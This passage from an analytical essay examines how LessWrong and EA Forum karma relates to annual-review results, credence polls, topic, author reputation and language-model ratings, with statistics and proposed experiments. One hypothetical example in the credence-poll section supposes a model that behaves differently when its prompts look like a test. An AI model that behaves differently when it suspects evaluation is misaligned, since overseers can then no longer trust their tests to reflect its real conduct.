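The main limitation here is that the game measured preference. That may be all there is to measure for a picture of a dog, but the alignment post most readers prefer can still contain a fatal error, and fifty independent readers might all miss it. The experiment gives some reason to ignore small differences between scores, but the 68% and 90% figures don't apply to the correctness of posts.

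### What happens when a site hides scores

If visible scores distort votes, hiding them is an obvious remedy. In 2013, Reddit began letting moderators hide the scores of new comments for up to a day. *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit* (Tausczik and Cupani, 2020) compared 34 software and data-science sections that used this option with 34 similar ones that didn't.

| | Scores visible | Scores hidden at first |
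|---|---|---|
| Posts with at least one reply | 71% | 80% |
| Replies with links, per post | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Blocks of code in replies, per post | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Poor replies, per post | 0.10 | 0.16 |

More posts got a reply where moderators hid scores, and the replies included more links but also more poor contributions. They contained fewer blocks of code, which take effort to write. Tausczik and Cupani suggest that hiding scores makes people less afraid to join in but gives them less reason to work hard on a reply. Tausczik and Cupani also expected more debate, but found no significant difference in how often people expressed agreement or disagreement.

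Moderators chose whether to hide scores, so this wasn't a randomised experiment, and the matching could adjust only for measured differences, such as a section's size and age. The typical section hid scores for just one hour, and readers could still sort comments by score then. The study also couldn't show when people voted, so it leaves open whether hiding scores made votes more independent.

Tildes, another discussion site, hid vote counts on comments for just over a week. *Comment vote counts are now visible again* announced the end of the trial and asked users what they thought of it. One replied that the site felt smaller and lonelier without the numbers.

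LessWrong users have had tools for hiding scores and names almost since the site began. The best known, the "anti-kibitzer", is named after people who give unwanted advice during a game. A user called Marcello wrote it as a browser script, and LessWrong later added it to the site's settings. While using it, Marcello found that several comments that seemed to be Yudkowsky's were someone else's, and that some apparent trolls had made good arguments. The feature disappeared when the team rebuilt the site. About ten years after the first script, Marcello released a new one, described in *LessWrong v2.0 Anti-Kibitzer (hides comment authors and vote counts)*, which replaces each name with a coloured bar so that readers can still follow a conversation. GreaterWrong has a similar button, and LessWrong has a setting that hides usernames until the reader moves the cursor over them.

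A user of the new script noticed that comments were still sorted by karma, so their position roughly revealed their scores even with the numbers hidden. Readers can avoid this by changing the sort order. One early user suggested recording how people vote with and without the tool, but there seem to be no published results from such a comparison. Any results might not apply to other voters, because the people who install such a script are probably those who already worry most about copying others.

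Turner proposes that LessWrong, by default, hide karma and agreement votes for the first hour after someone posts a comment, and move names and scores below the text. Oliver Habryka mainly objects that readers can't read everything and need some sign of quality before they decide what to open. Another commenter pointed out that hiding early scores would stop people from correcting unfair downvotes, a kind of correction that Muchnik, Aral and Taylor observed on the news site. One reader had tried hiding the signals, lost much of their motivation to read LessWrong, and turned them back on after about a week. Another said that high karma makes them look harder for a serious flaw, because finding one would earn more credit.

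Someone in the same discussion suggested an A/B test, in which two random groups of users see different versions of the site. A person with hundreds of hours of experience with such tests replied that they had almost never learned anything useful from them. Another suggestion was to add random noise to the displayed scores and check whether votes followed it. For example, some readers of a post with 40 points would see 45 and others 35. The site would still rank the post by its true score, so both groups would find it in the same place, and a difference in their votes would be evidence of copying.

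LessWrong could probably run this test with its existing audience. Suppose that 5% of readers normally upvote a post, and that seeing the higher score raises this share by 32%, to 6.6%, the same relative increase that fake upvotes produced on the news site. LessWrong would need about 3,350 readers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and could spread them over many posts. A smaller effect would require many more readers, and users would have to accept that some of the scores they saw were deliberately wrong.

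## How far karma agrees with later judgements

Experiments with random votes show that early votes can move a score, but not how closely the final score matches what people think of the post later. One can measure that by comparing a post's karma with a judgement people made a year or more afterwards. The annual review is the main source of such judgements on LessWrong. These data are observational, so they can show how far two measures agree but rarely why.

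### The posts of 2018

The first annual review covered posts from 2018. Ben Pace reports in *2018 Review* that 59 of the 430 eligible users voted, evaluating 75 posts. The team released a spreadsheet with each post's karma and review vote total. Readers commenting under the results, in the thread *Bounty offered for Analysis of the Results*, used it to calculate how closely the two measures were related.

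A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relation. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one measure that can be accounted for by a straight-line prediction from the other.

| Karma compared with | Correlation | Shared variation |
|---|---|---|
| Total of review votes | 0.355 | 13% |
| The same, without one outlier | 0.425 | 18% |
| Position in the final ranking | 0.46 | 21% |

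The outlier was a post that voters pushed down to −140, apparently because they disliked its author. The correlation with position was −0.46, which is negative only because the best position has the lowest number. It is stronger than the other correlations partly because three posts finished far ahead of the rest, with totals of 209, 183 and 133, while the fourth had 98. A straight line fits totals with such large gaps badly, but a ranking counts each gap as a single step.

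A correlation of 0.425 is modest. If both measures followed a bell curve, the post with more karma would also have the higher review total in about 64% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation is also imprecise because it is based on only 74 posts. If these were a random sample, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.22 to 0.60.

One reader of the scatterplots thought the relation was fairly good up to about 150 karma and unclear above that, and took this as weak evidence of information cascades. LessWrong users always voted at their maximum strength until June 2018, and a developer suggested that this might explain the pattern instead, by inflating the scores of very popular posts in the first half of the year.

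One would expect the correlation to fade above 150 karma even without cascades, because correlations tend to weaken when one looks only at the top of the range. Posts there differ less in karma, while their review totals still vary for other reasons. Similarly, height predicts basketball skill much better among all adults than among professional players. There were also few posts above 150 karma.

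### Why Habryka wanted a low figure

A year later, 88 people voted on 116 posts from 2019. Oliver Habryka wrote in *2019 Review* that there had been "little correlation" between karma and the vote in both years, but he gave no number for either. He was pleased, because he uses the comparison to check whether the review is worth the effort. If the review produced nearly the same ranking as karma, people could sort by karma instead and save two months of work.

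The 2018 correlation between karma and review totals was 0.425, which could fit both a reader's description of the relation as decent and Habryka's description of it as little. Karma was clearly better than nothing as a guide to the review, but it left more than 80% of the variation in review totals unexplained. A correlation of that size can be a real help in choosing what to read from a long list, but very little help in predicting whether a particular post will look good in a year.

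A low correlation is a weaker argument for the review than Habryka suggests, though, because a random ranking would also have a correlation of about zero with karma. Some of the disagreement in 2018 must be noise, since voters cast only 1,272 votes on the 75 posts, or about 17 per post. Suppose that another 59 voters would have produced totals that correlated 0.6 with the actual ones. Then even a perfect measure of such voters' average opinion could correlate only √0.6, or 0.77, with the actual totals. The observed 0.425 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.55 between karma and the voters' average opinion.

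So Habryka's check can show that the review isn't redundant. He also says he trusts its ranking much more than karma's, but the case for that depends on whether people judge better after a year and with written criticism available.

### Two distortions that pull in opposite directions

These calculations include only nominated posts. LessWrong users wrote 1,703 posts in 2018, and the correlation covers the 75 that voters evaluated. The calculations therefore leave out the many low-karma posts that nobody remembered, which are the clearest cases of agreement between karma and later opinion.

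The size of this effect depends on how much the selection narrows the range of karma. If r is the correlation among all posts, and u is the spread of karma among the selected posts as a fraction of the spread among all posts, the correlation in the selected group is

r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

If the true correlation is 0.7 and the spread is halved, r′ is 0.44. So a figure like the one for 2018 could come from a much stronger relation across the whole site. The formula assumes that people nominate posts based only on karma. In practice, a post with little karma usually gets nominated only if someone thinks it is exceptional, while a famous post can be nominated without that. Low-karma finalists will therefore be unusually good for their scores, which weakens the correlation further.

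The other distortion makes karma appear to agree with the review more than it should. People vote in the review mainly on posts they have read, and they are more likely to have read posts with high karma, because LessWrong displays those more prominently. In the 2018 review, voters left about 71% of their possible votes neutral and cast 4.8 positive votes for every negative one. When most votes are positive, a post's total grows with the number of people who vote on it. A post that twenty people rate at +2 on average gets 40 points, while one that eight people rate at +4 gets only 32, even though its average rating is twice as high.

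Many review voters probably also voted on the same posts when they first appeared. If their tastes haven't changed, some of the agreement is the same people giving the same opinion twice. The order in which a site lists posts can also influence later judgements. The EA Forum listed posts by karma when it asked users to mark the most valuable ones of 2022, and *Posts from 2022 you thought were valuable or underrated* mentions this in a warning about biases in the results.

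Nobody has measured the net effect of these distortions, and even its direction is uncertain, so 0.425 could be too high or too low.

### The posts of 2022

The review of 2022's posts was much larger. According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, published in February 2024, 333 people cast 5,007 votes. Of the year's 5,330 posts, 168 reached the final vote, and 161 of those finished with a positive total. The table below compares these results with the posts' karma in 2025.

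| Posts from 2022, by karma | Reached the final vote | Finished in the review's top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 25 | 24 | 19 |
| Next 25 | 17 | 12 |
| The other 5,280 | 127 | 19 |

Of the fifty posts with the most karma, 31 also finished in the review's top fifty. Fifty posts chosen at random would include about 0.5 such posts on average. The review's top ten were all among the 34 posts with the most karma. Karma therefore worked very well for finding the posts that later voters valued, and a correlation among finalists alone would hide much of this success.

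Karma was much better at separating the leading posts from the rest than at putting the leading posts in order. Among the 161 posts with positive totals, a post from the karma top fifty finished above a post from outside it in 87% of pairs. When both posts came from the karma top fifty, the one with more karma finished higher in only 60% of pairs. For the 41 posts in the karma top fifty that reached the final vote, the rank correlation, which compares the two orders and ignores the size of the gaps, was about 0.29. Chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about 7% of the time.

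Some individual differences are large. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* had 338 points and finished 133rd. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* had 395 points and finished 116th. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* was outside the top fifty by karma but finished 13th.

The nine posts from the karma top fifty that missed the final vote had no written review. They include *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do*, about an image generator released that year, and *Looking back on my alignment PhD*. Voters had no chance to accept or reject these posts in the final vote. A post can lack a review because nobody thought it worth one, or because each of its admirers assumed that someone else would write it.

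The karma scores in this comparison date from 2025, by which time the "Best of LessWrong" display had probably brought the review's winners more readers and more upvotes. Some of the agreement could therefore come from the review influencing karma.

A smaller set of scores avoids this problem. In December 2023, before the final vote, the LessWrong team published a table of 2022's posts by pingback count, the number of links to each post from other posts on the site. Of those posts, 38 also appear in the review's final ranking. For these 38, the rank correlation between karma at that time and review position is about 0.70, so karma accounts for nearly half of the variation in rank. Posts entered the table because of links rather than karma, so they could differ more in karma than those in the top fifty, which would help explain why the correlation is so much higher than 0.29. It can't be compared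 directly with the 2018 figures either, because the selection was different.

Pingbacks are a rough later measure of a post's influence. A writer creates one by linking to the post in a new piece of work, which takes more effort than voting. A post with many pingbacks has probably entered the site's conversation, but writers may be linking to it to attack it or to cite it as a standard example of a mistake. An author who publishes a series can also link each part to the others, and popular posts get more links because more writers have read them.

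### What a score of 100 predicts

When a new LessWrong post reaches 100 karma, a bot opens a market on Manifold, a play-money betting site, on whether the post will finish in the top fifty of the annual review. Every market starts at a probability of 14%.

*The LessWrong team was selling dollars for 86 cents* counts 364 posts from 2024 with at least 100 karma. At most about 14% of them could have reached the top fifty in the 2024 Review, and the share is lower if some of the fifty had less than 100 karma. *Voting results for the 2024 Review* gives a total of 4,826 posts for the year, so a post chosen at random had about a 1% chance. A post with at least 100 karma was therefore at most about 13 times as likely as a random post to reach the top fifty, and at least six in seven such posts missed it.

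The bettor thought that many of these markets were easy to profit from, because some types of popular post almost never do well in the review. Examples include a fundraising appeal, the results of a community survey, April Fools' jokes and the news that Daniel Kahneman had died. People presumably upvoted the Kahneman post to express condolences, and few of them would nominate a link to an obituary as one of the year's best posts.

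These examples rest on the bettor's intuition, and the post appeared before the review of 2024's posts had finished. But they suggest that much of the gap between karma and the review exists because some posts are of interest only for a short time. A fundraising appeal can deserve its upvotes and still be of no interest a year later. Its failure in the review isn't evidence that its karma was a mistake, let alone that anything in it was false.

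### The EA Forum's longer view

The EA Forum held a Decade Review in which users voted on posts up to ten years old. About six months later, Nathan Young's *Karma Police* compared the results with karma. It found a correlation of 0.47 between the rankings of the top 150 posts from the Decade Review and the top 371 by karma. Young considered this a passing grade for karma.

More than half of the 150 posts weren't among the 371, so Young had no karma rank for them and gave each one an arbitrary rank of 1,000. A post in 372nd place therefore counted the same as one in 3,000th. The 0.47 depends heavily on whether a post was in the karma list at all. Replacing 1,000 with another number would have changed it, so its closeness to LessWrong's 0.46 is a coincidence.

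Fewer than 75 of the Decade Review's top 150 posts were in the karma list, so at least 297 of that list's 371 posts (80%) weren't in the top 150. Karma looks like a worse signal here than it did for LessWrong's 2022 posts. However, the two lists have different lengths, and voters looking back over ten years may have forgotten good posts. Young noticed that several influential books and podcasts were missing from the Decade Review's results.

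Karma from different years is also hard to compare. A commenter on *Getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy* recalled that every vote on the EA Forum was worth one point until late 2018, when a new version of the site introduced strong upvotes and doubled the weight of some users' normal votes. As far as the commenter knew, the site never recalculated the older votes. The forum also had fewer readers in its early years. Young used the forum's inflation-adjusted scores to reduce this problem, but an adjustment based on the average post can't show how a particular old post would have done with today's audience.

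Another EA Forum user compared karma with the researcher Nuño Sempere's estimates of the value of early EA Forum Prize winners. Sempere had made these estimates in "quality-adjusted research papers", a unit meant to put small and large contributions on one scale. For eight of these posts, the correlation between karma and estimated value was 0.4. If the two were unrelated, a sample this small would show a correlation at least that strong about 30% of the time (p = 0.3). The 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.9, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate negative relation to a very strong positive one.

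The user also tried the logarithm, square root and square of karma, and got about 0.4 each time. The best-fitting line implied that a particularly valuable paper was worth 475 karma, while the user thought it should be around 10,000. All eight posts had won prizes, which narrowed the range again. The method is interesting, but the comparison is very weak evidence about karma.

### Judgements of value and beliefs about claims

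Sempere's estimates are one person's opinion of how much each post helped. The two forums' reviews record what many people valued when looking back, and pingbacks record what writers thought worth mentioning. None of these measures whether a post is true. In the review of 2022's posts, a vote of +1 meant roughly "good", +4 "important" and +9 "extremely important". A voter could honestly give +9 to a post whose main argument they thought had failed, if the failure taught people something.

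The organisers of the 2018 review planned a final vote that would ask separately which posts seemed useful and which seemed "epistemically sound", meaning roughly that their reasoning and evidence held up. The published results gave a single total for each post. One commenter on the results worried that voters had been "ranking posts by prestige" and wanted separate questions about truth, usefulness and reputation. If prestige affects both karma and review votes, the two can agree without either reflecting whether a post is correct.

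Asking people about specific claims comes closer. In January 2021, four days before the announcement of the voting phase for 2019's posts, a LessWrong user called Bird Concept published *Credence polls for 26 claims from the 2019 Review*. The polls ask readers for their credence in each claim, meaning how likely they think it is to be true, whatever they think of the post that made it.

Readers of the researcher's imaginary post about test-like prompts might give an average credence of 90% to the claim that the model behaved differently when its prompts looked like a test, 60% to the claim that the difference would remain with prompts of equal length, and 25% to the claim that larger models would show a larger difference. A karma score of 150 could accompany these averages or the same averages in reverse order. The spread of answers matters too, because an average of 50% can mean that everyone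 is unsure, or that half the readers are certain the claim is true and half are certain it is false.

Later evidence can then show how good the readers' judgement was. A common method is the Brier score, the average squared difference between each credence and the outcome, with 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Suppose that later experiments confirm the first claim and refute the other two. The readers' average credences would score

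(0.1² + 0.6² + 0.25²) / 3 ≈ 0.14

A perfect Brier score is 0, and someone who answered 50% to every question would get 0.25. Nobody can calculate a similar score from karma, because 150 karma isn't a prediction that could turn out wrong.

Even a credence poll measures only belief until somebody tests the claims, and the people who answer may share the blind spots of the people who voted. A poll also requires a claim precise enough to be true or false. Many well-known alignment posts mainly offer a new concept or a way of dividing up a problem, which readers can find useful or useless but can't assign a probability to.

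## The influence of topic, electorate and author on scores

Two equally sound posts can get very different scores if only one covers a subject every reader has an opinion on. Scores also depend on which readers vote, and may depend on whose name is on the post.

### Subjects that everyone can judge

The EA Forum's ten highest-karma posts of 2022 were all about the effective altruism community. But community posts overall received less than a third of the karma that users gave that year.

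Two members of the forum's staff explained this by the overlap between audiences. People who work on animal welfare and people who work on forecasting may be unable to judge posts about each other's fields, but both have views on the community they belong to. Since most votes are upvotes, a post that more people feel able to vote on usually gets a higher score. The same thing happens within a topic. One of the staff pointed out that a complaint about the site's font will probably get more replies than a proposal to improve fact-checking. People often call this bikeshedding, after a fictional committee that approves a nuclear reactor in minutes and then argues at length about a bicycle shed.

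Suppose 1,000 people open each of two LessWrong posts, and every vote is worth one point. The first post is a proof about neural networks that only 60 of them can follow, and half of those 60 upvote it. The second is an essay on procrastination that everyone can follow, and 10% upvote it. The proof gets 30 points and the essay gets 100, although the people who could follow the proof were five times as likely to upvote it as the essay's readers were to upvote the essay. The essay then stays on the front page longer and collects more votes.

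Some EA Forum users replied that the community posts may have deserved their scores. One had found really valuable a post about the movement's spending and some later posts about the collapse in late 2022 of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors. Another asked what entitled the staff to decide which posts were more important. A third argued that good technical posts often get low karma, but that posts with high karma are usually good.

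The staff's figures can't settle this because they don't measure quality separately, but they show that the list of top posts misrepresented what users had voted for overall. The argument about false positives is also weaker when applied to correctness than to enjoyment. The user who made it accepted that a post can be interesting and accessible but wrong, and that most readers aren't qualified to judge a specialist post.

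LessWrong's moderators keep site politics out of the main list by default, so community posts should have less of an advantage there, but accessible posts probably still have one. A researcher who writes on LessWrong reported that two posts that took about a month of full-time work got 71 and 36 karma, while three that took a few hours each got 57, 60 and 121. The researcher attributed this to the slow posts being full of technical detail and the quick ones having more stories, rants and speculation. Another regular writer put a lot of effort into posts that scored 241, 295, 336 and 2, and had aimed the three high-scoring ones specifically at LessWrong's readers.

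These are only a few examples, and the writers chose them themselves. But each writer used the same name on all their posts, so fame can't explain why some of those posts did so much better than others.

One remedy is to compare a technical post only with others on its subject. An EA Forum user suggested ranking a post under each of its topic tags and taking the median rank. A post near the top of several small fields could then outrank a moderately popular community post. The user hadn't tested the idea and noted that authors might leave out the more competitive tags.

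### Different voters, different winners

The winner of the annual review of 2020's posts depended on whose votes were counted. One of the two leading posts was about microCOVID.org, a website for estimating the risk of catching COVID-19 from everyday activities. The other was "Draft report on AI timelines", Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when AI might become powerful enough to transform the world.

| Votes counted | First place |
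|---|---|
| All voters | microCOVID.org, by a very wide margin |
| Voters with at least 1,000 karma | "Draft report on AI timelines" |
| Alignment Forum members | "Draft report on AI timelines", by a wide margin |
| All voters, with those above 1,000 karma counting triple | microCOVID.org, by a wide margin |

A commenter suggested doubling the high-karma group's votes instead, and noticed that this gives the same ranking as averaging the first two sets of results, the high-karma totals and the totals from all voters. If a post's total is E from the high-karma group and N from everyone else, doubling gives 2E + N, which is the sum of E and E + N. The commenter had no special reason for choosing 2. A large enough weight would have made Cotra's report the winner, so the official first place depended on a fairly arbitrary number.

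In the rest of the top ten, all voters and the high-karma group disagreed only about which of two posts should come tenth. The choice of electorate therefore affected first place much more than it affected which posts did well.

Alignment Forum members may have preferred the report because they were better able to judge it, or because it was about their own field. Many other voters had presumably spent 2020 wondering whether it was safe to see their friends, which may be why they preferred the other post. Voters could prefer one post without thinking the other was wrong.

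The same ambiguity affects the two scores on a technical post. Suppose two posts each have 150 karma on LessWrong, but one has 60 points from Alignment Forum members and the other has 15. The first has more support from people who know the field, which is some evidence that its argument is sound. That evidence is limited, because eight strong votes worth 8 points each would be enough to reach 60. The second post may have an error that specialists noticed, or it may be an introduction to material they already knew.

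Posts on both LessWrong and the EA Forum allow a more direct comparison, since the text and the author are the same. *I modeled how much LW karma crossposts get based on EA karma* covers 189 such posts from March to September 2025. Its author sorted the posts into six categories and estimated how much LessWrong karma goes with a given amount of EA Forum karma in each category.

| Category | Posts | LessWrong karma per 100 EA Forum karma |
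|---|---|---|
| Productivity and rationality | 20 | 161 |
| AI safety, hypothetical | 71 | 151 |
| AI safety, practical | 31 | 97 |
| AI safety, factual | 32 | 81 |
| Maximisation, outside AI safety | 24 | 43 |
| Other causes, mostly animal welfare and biosecurity | 11 | 35 |

A difference in the number of voters on the two sites could raise or lower all these figures together, but it can't explain why the figures differ from one another by a factor of more than four. LessWrong voters apparently care much more about some subjects than EA Forum voters do. The hypothetical posts on AI safety also did nearly twice as well as the factual ones, which matters when comparing a speculative essay with a report of an experiment.

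The individual figures are rough. The model fits a straight line through zero for each category, which gives a post with 300 EA Forum karma nine times the influence of one with 100, so in a category of 11 posts, one or two popular ones could largely determine the result. The model accounts for 59.4% of the variation in LessWrong karma, but its author warns against relying on that number because forcing the lines through zero changes its meaning. Some authors are also better known on one site than on the other, so part of the apparent difference between topics may be due to authors.

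### Skill and reputation

"Affordance Widths", the outlier at −140 in the review of 2018's posts, is the clearest case in which an author's name seems to have lowered a score. Only users with at least 1,000 karma could vote that year, so those who marked it down were established members of the site. Nobody knows how many of them voted on the name alone. Some may have felt that the review shouldn't honour this author, whatever the merits of the argument. The score is therefore almost useless as evidence about whether the post is correct.

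Success by well-known authors is easier to find but harder to interpret. In the review of 2024's posts, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI, took first place and had six posts in the top fifty. Luck is not a plausible explanation, because someone who wrote twenty average posts, each with a 1% chance of reaching the top fifty, would have had less than one chance in ten million of placing six. Carlsmith's posts may have been much better than average, voters may have been more generous because they knew his name, or both, and the count is consistent with any of these. Winning posts in the same series are also not independent successes, because a reader who enjoys the first part is likely to read and vote for the others.

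More data of the same kind wouldn't help much to separate the effect of fame from that of quality. If a site hid all names, karma depended only on quality, and half of the variation in quality was between authors, an author's average karma over many earlier posts would still account for about half of the variation in new scores. None of that would be an effect of fame. Adjusting for an author's number of followers has the same flaw, because people gain followers partly by writing well.

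Voters can reasonably let an author's reputation influence their votes. A reader who can't check a proof, for example, has good reason to put more trust in an author whose earlier proofs held up. But if a post has a high score partly because voters trusted its author, a reader who treats the score and the author's name as independent reasons to believe the post counts the author's reputation twice.

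*Should you write longer comments?*, a 2015 analysis by cleonid, found that the relationship between the length of a LessWrong comment and its upvotes differed between authors. For Yudkowsky and for Scott Alexander, who wrote on the site as Yvain, average upvotes rose almost in proportion to comment length, but for the previous month's ten top contributors as a group they rose only slightly. Readers may have been more willing to finish a long comment by a famous writer, or the two may have written at length only when they had something good to say. A reader who reanalysed the data warned that such "superstars" were not representative of other users.

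### Rating the text without the name

There seems to be no published regression of LessWrong karma on author identity or follower count. The closest work uses language models to rate posts, which could in principle show how well a post should have done on its text alone.

Matt Brooks, Alejandro Botas and Rob Gordon analysed EA Forum posts from 2024 and 2025. Botas had language models grade every fourth post from 1 to 10 on reasoning, use of evidence, overall epistemic quality and other criteria, including "Author Fame". The model based the fame grade on information about the author from its training and on how many posts the author had recently published. Fame correlated slightly more with the measures of quality than with measures of engagement, such as how attention-grabbing the title was, which Botas found mildly reassuring.

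It would be more reassuring if the grades were known to measure quality. Botas checked them against karma, and concluded that they were improving because more capable models produced grades closer to karma. That is a reasonable first check on the models, but it means the same grades can't be used to test whether karma is biased. If voters favour famous authors and a model learns to imitate voters, its grades will agree with karma. Botas also notes that a post's text can reveal information about its author. He left out accuracy because it was hard to define in a form that a model could grade, so even a perfect version of these grades wouldn't show which posts were right.

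Brooks and his colleagues also ranked authors by the attention they received, using a version of PageRank in which each comment counts as a link from the commenter to the post's author. Toby Tremlett, whose job includes making the forum a good place for discussion, came first. Vasco Grilo, another prolific author, scored 8.9 times as high as the author in 37th place. Attention on the forum is very unequal, but this ranking can't show whether the posts deserved it.

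*EA Forum cards* (cguth7) has the opposite problem of too little variety. It uses GPT-5.5 to score up to ten posts by each of the 30 EA Forum authors with the most karma, on 41 dimensions of subject, style and quality. It doesn't include authors with little karma, so it can't show what the successful ones do differently.

A stronger test of automated rating comes from the annual review-writing contest run by the blogger Scott Alexander. In *I've Solved Content Discovery! Conditions May Apply* (2026), philosophybear had two of Anthropic's language models, Haiku and Opus, score 57 of the contest's essays. Each model saw two essays at a time and gave both a score from 0 to 10. Every essay appeared in ten pairs and came first in five of them, because the models tended to favour the first essay. The average of the two models' rankings correlated at 0.76 with the readers' ranking. Four of the five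 finalists in the sample were also in the models' top five, and the other came 19th.

Many of the contest's finalists had small audiences or none, so an existing following is unlikely to explain much of this agreement. The text alone apparently contains a lot of information about what readers will like. The sample had no winners and no essays over 8,000 words, and the readers' exact ranking was unknown for some groups of essays. philosophybear also notes that the models were predicting popularity, which can differ from quality.

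*Getting Claude to rank the Inkhaven bloggers* (2026) applies a similar method to authors. Inkhaven is a writing residency whose members publish a post every day for 30 days. Claude Opus 4.6 saw the titles and opening 4,000 characters of eight posts at a time, without the authors' names, and ranked them by how much a typical rationalist reader would want more of the same. A Bradley-Terry model then turned the rankings into scores. In this model, the probability that post i beats post j is

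P(i beats j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ))

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the posts' scores. Averaging the scores of each author's posts gave a ranking of authors. The ranking was uncertain near its lower end, since the post in 20th place made the top twenty in only 22% of repeated samples.

Comparing such scores with karma to see whether famous authors do better than their text predicts could overstate the effect of fame, because the model may miss some differences in quality. Suppose that famous authors' posts deserve 20 more karma points than other people's, and that a model detects only half of the difference in quality. After adjusting for the model's ratings, a gap of 10 points would remain, and it would look like a reward for fame even though it was due to quality. Independent expert judgements would help to measure how much a model misses. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science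 research* compares GPT-5 Pro's assessments of papers with those of paid human reviewers, which is a better check for this purpose than comparing them with votes.

### Hiding or changing the name

The best way to separate reputation from skill is to vary the name while keeping the text the same. LessWrong already has a setting that hides usernames, so it could show the author's name on each post to a random half of readers, hide it from the other half, and record what share of each group upvoted the post.

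Suppose that the results looked like this.

| Readers who upvote | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Posts by well-known authors | 8% | 6% |
| Posts by unknown authors | 3% | 3% |

The well-known authors lead by 5 percentage points when readers can see names and by 3 when they can't. The name therefore accounts for 2 of the 5 points, and the other 3 come from the posts themselves, including their subject and style. LessWrong would need about 2,550 readers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 8% and 6%. It could combine readers of many posts to reach that number.

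The site would have to hide names on the front page as well as on the posts, since a famous name also affects who opens a post. It would also have to leave the author's automatic strong vote out of the displayed score, because a starting score of 9 would show that the author isn't a newcomer. Some readers would still recognise an author's style or learn the name from a comment, which would make the measured effect too small.

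Well-known authors could also run a smaller experiment, as Gwern did with his decoy comments. The author would finish a post, then flip a coin to decide whether to publish it under their own name or from a new account. This order prevents them from putting their weaker ideas under the unknown name. However, a new account starts with a 1-point vote and moderators must approve its first post, so the experiment would measure the whole disadvantage of being new, not just the effect of an unfamiliar name.

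A third design would give volunteers the same unpublished post under a famous name, an invented name or no name, and ask them how much they liked it and how likely its main claim was to be true. The post could contain a deliberate error. If fewer readers found the error under the famous name, that would be direct evidence that reputation makes people less careful about correctness. The organisers would need the famous author's permission and would need to tell the volunteers afterwards who wrote the post.

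## What the annual review adds and misses

Karma mostly records the first impressions of whoever was reading the site that week. Around the time of the first annual review, in the winter of 2019–20, a member of the LessWrong team explained that the site depends largely on people who are slightly bored at work. They upvote what is exciting and comment on what is controversial, and writers can learn to aim for either. The team saw this as a problem and wanted a slower judgement that would also teach authors which kinds of post are worth writing.

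The idea for the annual review grew out of earlier doubts about curation. *Musings on LessWrong Peer Review*, from 2018, describes conversations in which the site's developers admitted that choosing about three posts a week made curation a weak signal. A post can be better than 90% of the others on the site and still not seem important six months later. The developers considered adding a "canon" above curation, but disagreed about what it would be. Oliver Habryka wanted it to contain the best current explanation of each idea, so that a better one could replace it. Others saw it as a set of works that people should know because of their place in the community's history. If a famous post turned out to be wrong, a historical canon would keep it, while a canon of the best explanations should drop it.

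*Musings on LessWrong Peer Review* notes that in academic publishing, a discredited idea is hard to dislodge once it has passed peer review and entered the textbooks. It raises the possibility of rewarding people for removing things from the canon, but admits that such a system would probably be harder to build. The annual review partly fixes the problem by delaying judgement for a year or more, but it considers each year's posts only once. If someone finds a serious flaw in a winning post four years later, there is no scheduled vote to reconsider its place in the "Best of LessWrong" display.

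In *The 2023 LessWrong Review*, Raemon (2024), a LessWrong developer who has organised several of the reviews, considers the list of best posts and the incentive to write lasting work to be only about half the point. The other half is that for two months many users think publicly about how the site's ideas fit together. Raemon wonders every November whether the review is worth the effort, then usually finds the reviewing rewarding. The organisers could therefore reasonably consider the review a success even if the ranking were poor, but it would be less useful to a newcomer who wants to know which posts to trust.

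### Spending 500 points

Ordinary karma votes are free, so a user can upvote every post they like. Each voter in the annual review instead has a budget of 500 points, and a vote of strength n costs

cost = n(n + 1) / 2

A vote of 1 uses 1 point, a vote of 4 uses 10 and a vote of 9 uses 45. This is a form of quadratic voting, in which the number of points used rises roughly with the square of the vote's strength. One user doubted that the scale was quadratic but withdrew the objection after Habryka supplied the formula above. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, suggested the name "triangular voting", since 1, 10 and 45 are triangular numbers.

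Under the formula, each extra unit of vote strength takes more points than the one before. The first takes 1 point, the second takes 2, and the ninth takes 9. Voters who want the most from their 500 points should therefore strengthen a vote only until the points for the next unit would be better used on another post, which makes each vote roughly proportional to how much they value the post. If every unit took the same number of points, they would do best to put all 500 on their favourite.

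Suppose that a dedicated reader remembers a hundred of the nominated posts and votes like this.

| Vote | Number of posts | Cost per post | Total cost | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +9 | 5 | 45 | 225 | 45 |
| +4 | 20 | 10 | 200 | 80 |
| +1 | 75 | 1 | 75 | 75 |
| **All** | **100** | | **500** | **200** |

If the same reader gave only votes of 9, the budget would cover eleven posts, with a total strength of 99. Concentrating the budget on favourites halves the reader's total influence. Unlike karma, the system also makes voters weigh posts against each other, because raising one post from +4 to +9 uses 35 points, enough to give three other posts +4 and five more +1. If a voter exceeds the budget, the system scales down all their votes in proportion.

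Most people can't use the whole budget, though. Someone who votes on six posts, two at each strength, uses 112 points for a total strength of 28. Even six votes of 9 would use only 270 points. During the review of 2024's posts, one user complained that 500 points was far too many, since very active readers would get more voting power and might raise some of their votes just to use up the budget. The complaint is fair, although someone who has read a hundred of the nominated posts also has more posts to compare.

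Voters can also save points by using negative votes, because only the differences between totals affect the ranking. Giving one post +9 and its rival nothing takes 45 points and creates a gap of 9, while giving them +4 and −4 takes only 20 points and creates a gap of 8. A commenter on the results for 2022's posts noticed that the best strategy is to make one's votes average zero, which in practice means giving −1 to many posts. The commenter thought the advantage was small but recalled people saying they had done this. A few votes of −1 are therefore poor evidence that anyone found fault with a post.

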